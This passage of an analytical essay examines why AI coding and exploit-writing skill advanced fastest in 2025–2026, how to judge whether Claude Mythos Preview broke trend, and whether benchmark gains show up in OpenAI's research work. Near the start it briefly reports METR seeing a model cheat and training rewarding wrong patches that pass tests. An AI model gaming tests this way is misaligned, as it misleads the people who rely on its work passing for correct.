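- A computer can check many at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
- It is possible to rank solutions from better to worse.

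This "law" is a rule of thumb, and software satisfies it less well than one might expect. *SWE-RM* (2025) contrasts software with mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known correct one. Automated pipelines produce most of the software tasks used in training, and nobody checks the quality of the tests for those tasks. Running a long task in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) also takes time, which limits how many attempts a company can make.

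*CodeMidas* cites earlier studies in which standard tests accepted incorrect programs. If a model is rewarded for a wrong patch that passes the tests, training makes similar patches more likely. This may be one source of the cheating that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR's results can't establish the cause.

A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how the model worked. One attempt may pass after careful debugging and another after a string of lucky guesses, yet both receive a 1. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had the model compare its own attempts at the same task when they had the same test result. The model's preferences became a small extra reward, which could never rank a failure above a pass. Two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model, improved on SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark. So even in programming, where tests are plentiful, they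 miss some useful information.

### Trying many times

A reliable check is also useful after training, because an agent can make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% success rate, 50 tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. But without a check on each answer, the user would have no good way to choose among the 50.

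The benefit depends on how accurate the check is. If it accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones, then at the same 5% success rate, an accepted answer is right about 72% of the time. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, that figure falls to 21%.

Google's AlphaEvolve relies mainly on this kind of search. Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. The system only has to solve that one problem, so what it learns doesn't need to apply to others.

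Hackers can benefit in the same way, since an agent that usually fails can still be worth running. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers already accept repeated failure, because each attempt costs little and a few successes can pay for the rest.

Mathematical answers are harder for a model to check than code. In a blog post on verifiability, Kim separates problems that a solver can check directly, such as a coding task that comes with tests, from contest mathematics, where checking relies on an answer key. The key is available during training, but a model working on a new problem doesn't have one. Formal proofs are an exception because a computer can verify them. Exploit writers can also check their work directly, by running the exploit to see whether it works.

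### What coding earns

Revenue from coding products grew extremely fast from 2025. The figures below are annualised, meaning they are recent revenue projected over a full year.

| Date | Product | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor | $500 million |
| July 2025 | Claude Code | over $200 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion |

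The June and July 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025), and those for later dates come from the investment firm InterCapital. Cursor is a code editor that competes with Claude Code but also pays to use Anthropic's models. Its revenue had grown tenfold since November 2024.

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Claude Code accounted for a minority of this revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Claude Code's revenue rate in February was about 13% of the company's rate for that quarter. Coding's full share must be larger because it includes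 what Cursor and similar customers pay, but these figures don't show how much larger.

A company's income can steer its training. Programmers who pay for a model bring the company realistic tasks and complain when the model fails at them. The company can then hire engineers to build similar tasks for training, and can justify using more computing power on them. This account is plausible, but companies publish too little about how they divide their training budgets for anyone to confirm it.

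The timing doesn't fit the money explanation well. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on training for coding with attracting its business customers, so the skill came before most of the income. The acceleration that Epoch AI found also dates from 2024, before Claude Code existed. Revenue therefore can't have started it, although the hope of revenue may have. Money better explains why companies kept concentrating on coding afterwards.

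AI companies are also among the heaviest users of their own coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or at least $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was above $7,000 a day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled about every month. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday.

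In September, Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, its core business plan. On that reading, Anthropic would have a reason to improve its models' coding even if no customer paid for it.

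Publicly known income from security is much smaller, and in the best-known case Anthropic gave the service away. It gave the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. The credits equal about two weeks of Claude Code's revenue at the February rate, and they probably cost Anthropic less than that because it counts them at list price. These amounts show what Anthropic was willing to give rather than what businesses would pay for security, but they don't suggest that hacking skill was a major source of income before spring 2026.

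### Five kinds of work compared

The table shows how the two explanations apply to each kind of work. Except for coding, the last column is a rough judgement because companies don't report revenue by type of task.

| Work | How to score it | Main problem with the score | Income for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Run tests | Tests can accept bad code or reject good code | Very large |
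| Exploit writing | Reproduce a crash or retrieve a secret | Some flaws are impossible to exploit | Probably small until 2026 |
| Mathematics | Compare with a known answer or check a formal proof | Ordinary written proofs need a reader | Probably small |
| Computer use | Inspect the files and settings at the end | Attempts are slow, and websites change | Growing, with a large potential market |
| Office work that needs judgement | Ask people or another model to rate it | Raters disagree, and rating takes time | Already large, with an even larger potential market |

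Mathematics is the most useful case for separating the explanations, because it is easy to check but has no product on the scale of Claude Code. Yet Epoch AI's mathematics index is one of the three series that accelerated with reasoning models, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may come from changing habits of disclosure, but the models have very likely become more useful too.

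Fast progress therefore doesn't require direct income, though money may still have played a role in mathematics. Companies may train on mathematics because they expect the reasoning to carry over to products that sell, and solving a famous problem is good publicity before a share sale.

Office work that needs judgement is nearly the opposite case. Businesses spend enormous sums on it and AI companies sell products for it, but the results are much less impressive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists, for November, a test of six models on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. When models tried to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Demand alone evidently hasn't made models good at this work.

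But AI may still be improving quickly at work it does poorly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scores long office projects partly by judging which of two results is better. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. This is a real gain over two months, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

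Computer use falls between these cases. A script can check the result, but each attempt takes many slow steps. By rough estimates from OSWorld, it started at a much lower level than coding and improved about as fast. Its later start could be due to slow attempts or to weaker commercial interest in the early years, and the available data can't separate these explanations.

WeirdML, the programming test that showed no acceleration, is the main exception to the idea that easy checking is enough for fast progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for the test's strict limits. If so, easy checking makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to put in the effort. Revenue is one reason to do so, but companies can have others, as in mathematics.

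Code and worked mathematics problems are also plentiful online, which would help models in both fields regardless of how companies score or sell the work. This makes mathematics a less clean test.

### Epoch AI's scores by domain

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of its capabilities index for software and mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the general index and 167 in software.

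Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Because these scores compare models with each other, and not the difficulty of mathematics with that of programming, they can't show that mathematics is ahead of coding or has improved faster.

Epoch AI also scales every domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software, the scaling would remove that difference, so the scores don't help determine which field sped up first.

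They can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a company's move from below average to above average in a field. Astra scores four points higher in mathematics than it does overall and two points lower in software, while Fable 5.1 scores three points higher in software. This partly matches the companies' businesses. InterCapital puts Claude's share of business coding at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gives the higher figure, 54%.

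A company that earns more from programmers may well put more effort into training its models for their work. It could equally have won those customers because its models were already better. A three-point gap between two models is weak evidence for either explanation, since it equals about two and a half months of progress at the general index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

### Spillover from coding to hacking

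Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which it calls "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026). The same improvements made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which goes further than the quoted words. A model can practise skills that help with hacking, such as tracing a crash or repairing a memory error, without anyone intending to teach it to write exploits. Outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the training data.

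Some skill very likely carries over between coding and exploit writing, because both involve reading unfamiliar code, running it, studying the errors and trying again. Zhuo and colleagues describe finding and exploiting flaws as similar to software development. They also argue that removing examples of exploits from the training data wouldn't remove a model's ability to write them, since that ability can come from general reasoning and coding skill.

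Mythos Preview was far above the earlier trend in exploit writing but, as far as METR could measure, close to the post-2024 trend in software. If its hacking skill came from coding, it is unclear why its coding skill did not also rise far above its trend.

A moderate improvement in coding could look like a leap in exploit writing, because an exploit has several parts that must all work and gains on each part compound, as they do across the steps of a simulated network attack. METR's test was also near its ceiling, so it may not have captured all of a larger gain in software. The training may also have included more security-related practice than Anthropic's short statement suggests.

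Better coding also doesn't always make a model better at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on ExploitGym than the older Opus 4.6 because it gave up too often. Exploit writing takes persistence as well as programming knowledge, which may be why Anthropic lists autonomy as a separate cause.

If spillover from coding explains much of the rise, the small income from security matters less. Companies improve coding because it is easy to check and sells well, and their models get better at hacking as a result.

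### What is easy to score is also easy to plot

This evidence is biased, because the fields with the best data are mostly those that reinforcement learning suits best. A program that can score a model during training can also score it on a benchmark. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have clear answers and checks that are fast, reliable and easy to run in bulk.

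Progress may have sped up in teaching, management or legal advice without anyone noticing, because no long series of scores exists for these fields. People may also see an acceleration in coding and mathematics and mistakenly assume that AI is improving faster at everything.

A general index doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI looks for diverse and economically valuable benchmarks, but each must have a score between 0 and 1, according to its *FAQ*. It therefore leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, which rank models by comparing them with each other. Artificial Analysis's rating for presentation also works by comparison, and it is the part of the office test on which Astra got worse.

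Suppose models gain 20 points a year at easily checked work and 8 points a year at everything else. If nine-tenths of the tests in a simple average cover easily checked work, the average rises by 18.8 points a year. If the two kinds of work had equal weight, it would rise by 14. Both averages are correct, but the higher one could badly mislead someone who wants to know how soon AI will transform most jobs.

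The objection also weakens the claim that these kinds of work moved "first". The evidence of an early acceleration is clearly better for coding than for office work, but partly because researchers measured coding earlier and more often. The evidence more firmly supports a difference in how capable the models are at each kind of work, since the best models of late 2026 write working exploits but still fall short on ordinary tasks that need judgement.

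None of this counts against the narrower claim that AI has improved faster on tests of hacking, because those tests are the right measure for that claim. The bias matters when someone extends the result to other work.

Researchers could reduce the gap with existing models by giving older and newer ones the same open-ended assignments and asking experienced people to compare the results without knowing which model produced them. Companies still offer some older models, and others have published weights, so one study could cover several years of releases. It would cost far more than running a test suite because the raters would have to read everything.

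## What a single model release can show

A single model far above a trend line doesn't prove that the trend has changed, because it may be there for reasons that won't apply to the next model. This matters for 2026 because the case for a second acceleration began with one release, Claude Mythos Preview.

### What counts as a discontinuity

To call a release a discontinuity, we need to know the earlier trend and how much longer progress at that rate would have taken to reach the same level. We also need later models to show whether the break was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

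AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such breaks in the history of technology, to help judge how likely one is in AI. The research group defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", and measures how early the progress arrived:

years early = (new value − last value) / old yearly rate − years since the last value

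In AI Impacts' example, progress had been 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 units is a gain of 200, which would have taken 100 years at that rate. It took five, so the record arrived 95 years early. The same calculation works for time horizons if we use their logarithms.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the cautious rules the group's researchers follow. They measure a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier data points, because one point can't establish a trend. After one surprising result, they keep the old rate of progress as their best guess, and they generally accept a faster rate only after two such results in a row. They call a discontinuity "robust" if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

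How far ahead of the trend something appears can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the older data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, which curves upwards ever more steeply.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were "large", meaning at least a hundred years' progress, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

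Two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, did not produce one either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies suggests, but it leaves the question open.

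These base rates are little help in judging Mythos Preview, whose estimated lead in exploit writing was seven months. On AISI's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a ten-year discontinuity would take more than 25 doublings, making the time horizon nearly 50 million times longer than expected. AI could make many jumps that matter to governments and businesses without any being large enough for AI Impacts to count.

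A jump can also be the first sign of a faster trend. In 1987, a new superconductor beat the temperature record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Airspeed records jumped by the equivalent of 19 years of progress in 1956, when their average growth went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Someone looking only at the first record couldn't have known whether faster growth would follow.

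### How a jump can look like a faster trend

Suppose eight models come out two months apart, and the time horizons of the first seven lie exactly on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months. If the eighth model's horizon is four times as long as the trend would give, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight horizons has a doubling time of about 3.4 months.

This happens because a point near the end of a series has a lot of influence on the slope. Raising one point by c doublings changes the slope by

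c × (t − average t) / Σ(t − average t)²

where t is the release date in months and the sum covers all the models. The last of the eight came out seven months after the average date, and the sum is 168. The change is therefore 2 × 7 / 168, or 0.083 doublings a month. Adding this to the original 0.213 gives 0.296 doublings a month, or one every 3.4 months. If a model in the middle of the series had jumped instead, the slope would hardly have moved. But the newest model is always at the end.

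If three more models follow, also two months apart, and improve at the old rate, they stay two doublings above the old line, and the jump is a one-time event. One straight line through all eleven models now gives a doubling time of about 2.9 months. The trend looks even faster, although the three added models improved only at the old rate.

We can avoid the mistake by allowing for a jump in the fit:

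y = a + b × t + c × s

Here y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, and s is 0 for models before the jump and 1 for models after it. The fit gives the original doubling time of 4.7 months and a jump of two doublings.

| Models | Kind of fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, all on the old line | One line | 4.7 months |
| Eight, with the last raised | One line | 3.4 months |
| Eleven, with the last four raised | One line | 2.9 months |
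| Eleven, with the last four raised | Line with a jump | 4.7 months |

Leaving out one model at a time wouldn't reveal a jump once several models are above the old trend. With the first eight models, removing the last one brings the doubling time back to 4.7 months. With all eleven, it stays between 2.8 and 3.0 months whichever model we remove, because the other raised models still make the fitted line steeper. AISI's leave-one-out range covers only models before Mythos Preview. It is good evidence that the old trend didn't depend on one model, but a similarly narrow range for a newer trend couldn't rule out a jump.

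Fitting the jump separately works perfectly here because the invented data have no noise. If the doubling time had changed to 2.9 months at the eighth model, the eleventh would have a horizon only 1.7 times as long as it has after a pure jump. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a real model, spanned a thirteenfold range. Three later models with that much uncertainty might not show whether the doubling time had changed.

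### Other reasons a model can stand out

Several other things can put a model above its trend or make it seem further above the trend than it is. Each is fairly simple to check for, though outsiders often can't do so.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Uneven gaps between releases | Compare the model with the trend at its release date, not with the previous model |
| A larger or more expensive model | Compare models of similar size or price, and see where the next model in the cheaper range lands |
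| A later checkpoint with the same name | Date every result and test both versions on the same tasks |
| A higher token budget | Run older models with the same budget, at several levels |
| A better harness | Run older models in the new harness and the new model in the old one |
| A test near its ceiling | Add harder tasks and see whether the lead survives |
| The best of many benchmarks | Choose the benchmark in advance, or report all of them |

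Uneven gaps between releases mostly mislead people who compare a model with its predecessor. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a company that releases a model every eight months will multiply its time horizon by 3.3 with each release, while one that releases every two months will multiply it by 1.3. The first company's releases look like bigger advances, though both companies are improving at the same rate. AI Impacts' formula accounts for this by subtracting the time since the last record.

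Models were already getting larger throughout the old trend, so a larger model can explain a lead only if size grew faster than usual. A company that builds its next size of model early may move ahead for a while, then drift back towards the trend as its spending returns to normal. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example of why cost matters. AI Impacts found that they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

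Results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how much the harness, the software around a model, can affect its score. Zvi quotes the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to its provider. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the same series, scored 54.9% and 98.2%. The gap between the two models is about 15 points in the standard harness and less than 2 in the adapted one. Comparing an old score from the standard harness with a new one from the adapted harness would show a large improvement, much of which came from the change of harness.

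With enough benchmarks, even an ordinary model will look exceptional on one of them. Suppose a model is exactly on trend, and testers measure its lead on 15 unrelated benchmarks, each with a typical random error of three months. On average, the best of the 15 results will put the model about five months ahead of trend. Real benchmarks overlap, so the effect is usually smaller, but companies also choose which results to put in an announcement.

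GPT-6.2 Astra's results also vary between tests. According to Zvi, it scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. Yet it only matched Anthropic's Fable model on Epoch AI's general index. Both results can be right, but someone who saw only the first would get a very different idea of the pace of AI progress from someone who saw only the second.

### When companies hold models back

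A trend chart normally places each model at its release date. If a company finished the model months earlier, the point is too far to the right. This distorts the slope only if the delay changes over time.

If every model came out three months after it was ready, the whole line would move three months to the right without changing its slope or the doubling time. The chart would still show accurately how fast public models are improving, but it would be three months behind the companies' own models.

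If the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is, because the releases are further apart than the advances behind them. If the delay shrinks, progress looks faster. For a delay that changes steadily,

measured doubling time = true doubling time × (1 + g)

where g is the number of months added to the delay for each month between finished models. Suppose ability really doubles every 4.7 months, and a company finishes a series of models over 16 months. If the delay grows from one month to five, g is 0.25 and the doubling time appears to be 5.9 months. If it shrinks from five months to one, the doubling time appears to be 3.5 months. A company in a hurry could therefore seem to have accelerated its research when it had only shortened its safety testing.

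A sudden change in the delay before release can look exactly like a one-time jump in progress. If companies used to wait six months to release a model and now wait two, every new model will seem four months further ahead of the earlier trend, and the slope will otherwise stay the same. If the delay suddenly grows, it could hide a real jump. If a company never releases its best model, that advance never appears on the chart.

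The best check would be to plot each model at the date the tested version was ready, but companies rarely publish those dates. AISI often gets access before launch, so it could date each result by when it received that version. That would remove part of the delay, though it wouldn't reveal how long the company had already used the model.

The timing of the announcement could make Mythos Preview's lead on the chart smaller or larger than its true lead. If Anthropic kept the model for longer than usual before announcing it, each extra month took one month off the measured lead. But Anthropic first released it only to selected partners, which may have let it announce the model earlier than it could have with a general release, and that would make the measured lead too large.

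### Applying the checks to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview meets the first two requirements for a discontinuity, on a scale of months rather than decades. AISI had a trend for timed hacking tasks before the model came out, and Epoch AI could fit one for its cyber index. The model was clearly ahead of both trends, but the size of the gap is uncertain because both trends were short and AISI's tasks were near the limit of what they could measure.

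Some alternative explanations for Mythos Preview's results fail. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier, so Mythos Preview didn't reflect an unusually long period of the company's progress. AISI gave models the same token cap on its timed tasks and used a simple harness. Epoch AI analyzed the two checkpoints separately and didn't rely on a single impressive benchmark.

The answer also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public results, found that Mythos Preview was on trend or a few weeks ahead on hacking tests, a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, though the model may have memorised some of the SWE-bench Pro answers. It also found the model essentially tied with GPT-5.5 on hacking, which suggests that the analysis relied on the weaker checkpoint, nearly saturated tests, or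 both. Its low estimate for hacking is therefore less convincing than Epoch AI's, but a lead of seven months applies to only one kind of work.

Model size is perhaps the most serious alternative explanation. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the release, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new range of models larger than Anthropic's Opus range. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved the first stage of training. However, his guess at the computing used roughly fits the longer industry trend. That amount could still have been unusually high for Anthropic, but the post's author couldn't find reliable figures.

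Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, gives some support to this explanation. It scored in line with the old trend on Anthropic's version of the general capabilities index, so whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not done the same for the company's cheaper models. This doesn't rule out a faster trend, because Anthropic probably developed Opus 4.7 too early for it to benefit much from the new methods or from Mythos Preview's help.

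Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, not to help from AI models. It gave outside reviewers more detail but hasn't published the evidence. If Anthropic is right, the jump doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development by then.

Anthropic's figures are also a real example of how one point can tilt a line. The company fitted its general index with a bend at different models and got very different results:

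| Place of the bend | Rate before | Rate after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 times |

If the bend is placed at the later date, the new trend covers only two months, so its higher rate is little more than the size of the jump divided by a very short time. The forum post's author read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two, so Mythos Preview is about four months ahead of the old trend, which sounds much less dramatic than progress at four times the normal speed.

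The author calculated what would happen if the faster rate continued and time horizons doubled every month. Starting from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, models would have reached 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work. The author thought this unlikely and suspected that the jump was an outlier. METR's November estimate for public models was much slower, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

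METR's later estimate for Anthropic, which included unreleased models, was also close to the lower speed-up, but it too does not separate any jump from a change in the trend's slope.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the old trend also depends on which models make up that trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi relays Ramez Naam's claim that it broke only Anthropic's own trend. In Naam's comparison, earlier Claude models were well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. Greenblatt doubts that the comparison is meaningful, and at least one of the older scores doesn't match the public figure, according to the forum post. Even if Naam is right about general ability, his argument doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, because AISI and Epoch AI compared it with models from several companies.

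### What the later releases add

GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and was also ahead of the trend on AISI's tasks and Epoch AI's index. This makes it much less likely that Mythos Preview's result was noise or something peculiar to Anthropic. But it adds almost no evidence about how fast ability is growing, because the two models were released at nearly the same time. They count as two in a row only in a narrow sense, so AI Impacts' rule would be a weak reason to accept a faster trend at that point.

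Taken alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, gives mixed evidence on whether the trend has sped up. Its failure on Zero Energy and its score on CyScenarioBench would fit a temporary lead that was starting to fade, but its ExploitGym score would not.

GPT-6 Astra's results make it unlikely that Mythos Preview was an outlier and that progress then returned to its earlier trend. They also fit a faster trend better than a single jump. The main weakness of this argument is that Sol may have been below what the industry could have achieved in July, which would make the step from Sol to Astra look larger than the industry's actual progress.

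GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy adds little to the case for acceleration, since GPT-6 Astra had already solved every completed run. The median cost of a successful run fell by more than half between the two models, which is hard to explain if companies were only buying better results with larger token budgets. But the drop can't show an acceleration, because there is no earlier trend in the cost of solving Zero Energy to compare it with.

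The newest release, Claude Fable 5.2, shows no new break from the earlier trend on general measures. It tied on Epoch AI's index, and Zvi reports that it leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting and ties with Astra at the setting below. These results count against the idea that every new flagship is now a leap in overall ability, but progress in hacking could still be speeding up, since a general index can easily miss it.

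The later releases are therefore evidence mostly against the two extreme readings, that Mythos Preview was a fluke or that it started a fourfold acceleration. They are weaker evidence against a one-time jump, and they aren't yet enough to reliably estimate a new doubling time for hacking.

AISI's next results may not show a trend either. The institute plans to correct the setup error in Zero Energy, improve the network's isolation and test models from starting positions both inside and outside it, according to Mathur. Those changes will make the range more realistic, but they will also make it a different test. Unless AISI also runs Sol and both Astra models on the new version, there will be no earlier trend to compare the next model's score with.

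## Whether the gains appear in real work

All the evidence described so far that AI is ahead of its earlier trend comes from tests. Naam argues that such tests exaggerate progress, based on data about what AI agents did for researchers at OpenAI and Google. There is strong evidence that AI does worse at real work than on tests, but much weaker evidence that it is also improving more slowly at real work.

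### Naam's comparison

Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's agents at tasks that would take about 9 minutes. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies tasks of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

The longer horizons are extrapolations. Naam converted scores on the capabilities index into time horizons at five points per doubling, so a five-point error would double or halve the gap. The METR chart he reproduces ends with an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the true gap is likely larger, but nobody has measured it directly.

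Much of the gap could come from differences in whose working time the estimates use. METR advises reading its task lengths as the time needed by someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. It found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, correcting for that difference would shrink the gap from 33 times to between about 2 and 7 times. Naam accepts that a gap of up to tenfold was expected but argues that the gaps he found are well beyond that.

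He also compares the companies' data with the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically. The scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Its creators had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot, and they have since updated their forecasts. Progress could fall short of such a fast forecast and still be faster than before.

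### What OpenAI counted as a task

METR and AISI give every model the same preselected tasks, whereas OpenAI looked at what its researchers had asked coding agents to do. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the company grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

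Leaving out uncertain outcomes could raise the success rate if researchers tend to abandon sessions when the agent is failing, or lower it if they tend to take a good result and move on without comment.

In OpenAI's November update, the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method after its September report, so the series in that report, which runs from January to July, can't be joined directly to the new one.

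In the September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half. The unaided rate is the right one to compare with METR's tests, where nobody helps the agent. But it counts a six-hour job as a failure if a researcher gave one hint, even though the researcher still saved most of a day.

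Long before an agent is reliable on half-hour tasks, it can complete some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, if it is given direction. This may be how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some of that length.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The rates below come from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

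| Task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates for broader categories of work from August to October. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure. Programming is among the weaker areas, although it has the steepest benchmark trends. This may be because the programming tasks OpenAI's researchers give agents are harder or less clearly specified than those in benchmarks.

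Because success rates differ so much between kinds of task, the average can change when people delegate different work. Suppose half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, which gives an average of 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of requests, the average rises to 63%, although the agents are no better at either job. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may come from such changes. In the September report, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates, technical help and monitoring, were among the uses that had grown most since January.

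A shift towards harder work would have the opposite effect. OpenAI also found that researchers were giving agents longer, higher-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a three-hour task in October may still be vaguer, or depend more on judgement, than a three-hour task in March. Either effect could be larger, so the published rates may overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

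The agents' budgets also changed. In October, the median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and agents ran for 11 times as many hours per researcher as in May. Much of this increase probably came from running more tasks at once. If researchers also let agents work longer on each task, some of the rise in the success rate came from higher spending.

### Whether the gap is growing

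Naam bases his case for slower progress on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which he says grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Google has published results for only one period, so its data can't show a rate of progress.

Four months is a short time to compare growth rates. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, benchmark horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.2 between June and October. Even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown, the gap would only have widened from about 15 times to 33 times. A modest change in the mix of tasks could produce much of that increase.

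The choice of success threshold matters even more. We can roughly estimate how much by fitting the horizon formula to the success rates OpenAI published for March and October. We take the typical task lengths in the two groups to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
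| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon barely grew. This is because success rates rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve and reduced its slope β from 1.0 to 0.66. Agents became much more likely to finish work that takes most of a day, but on this curve they still often fail at half-hour tasks.

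The 80% result is fragile because the 80% horizon is far from the lengths of the tasks used to calculate it. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about 6 months. A slightly worse result on long tasks would therefore make progress look three times as fast. OpenAI's monthly results, which Naam used, cover more task lengths, so his estimate should be more reliable, but it still depends on a threshold that is very sensitive to failures on short tasks.

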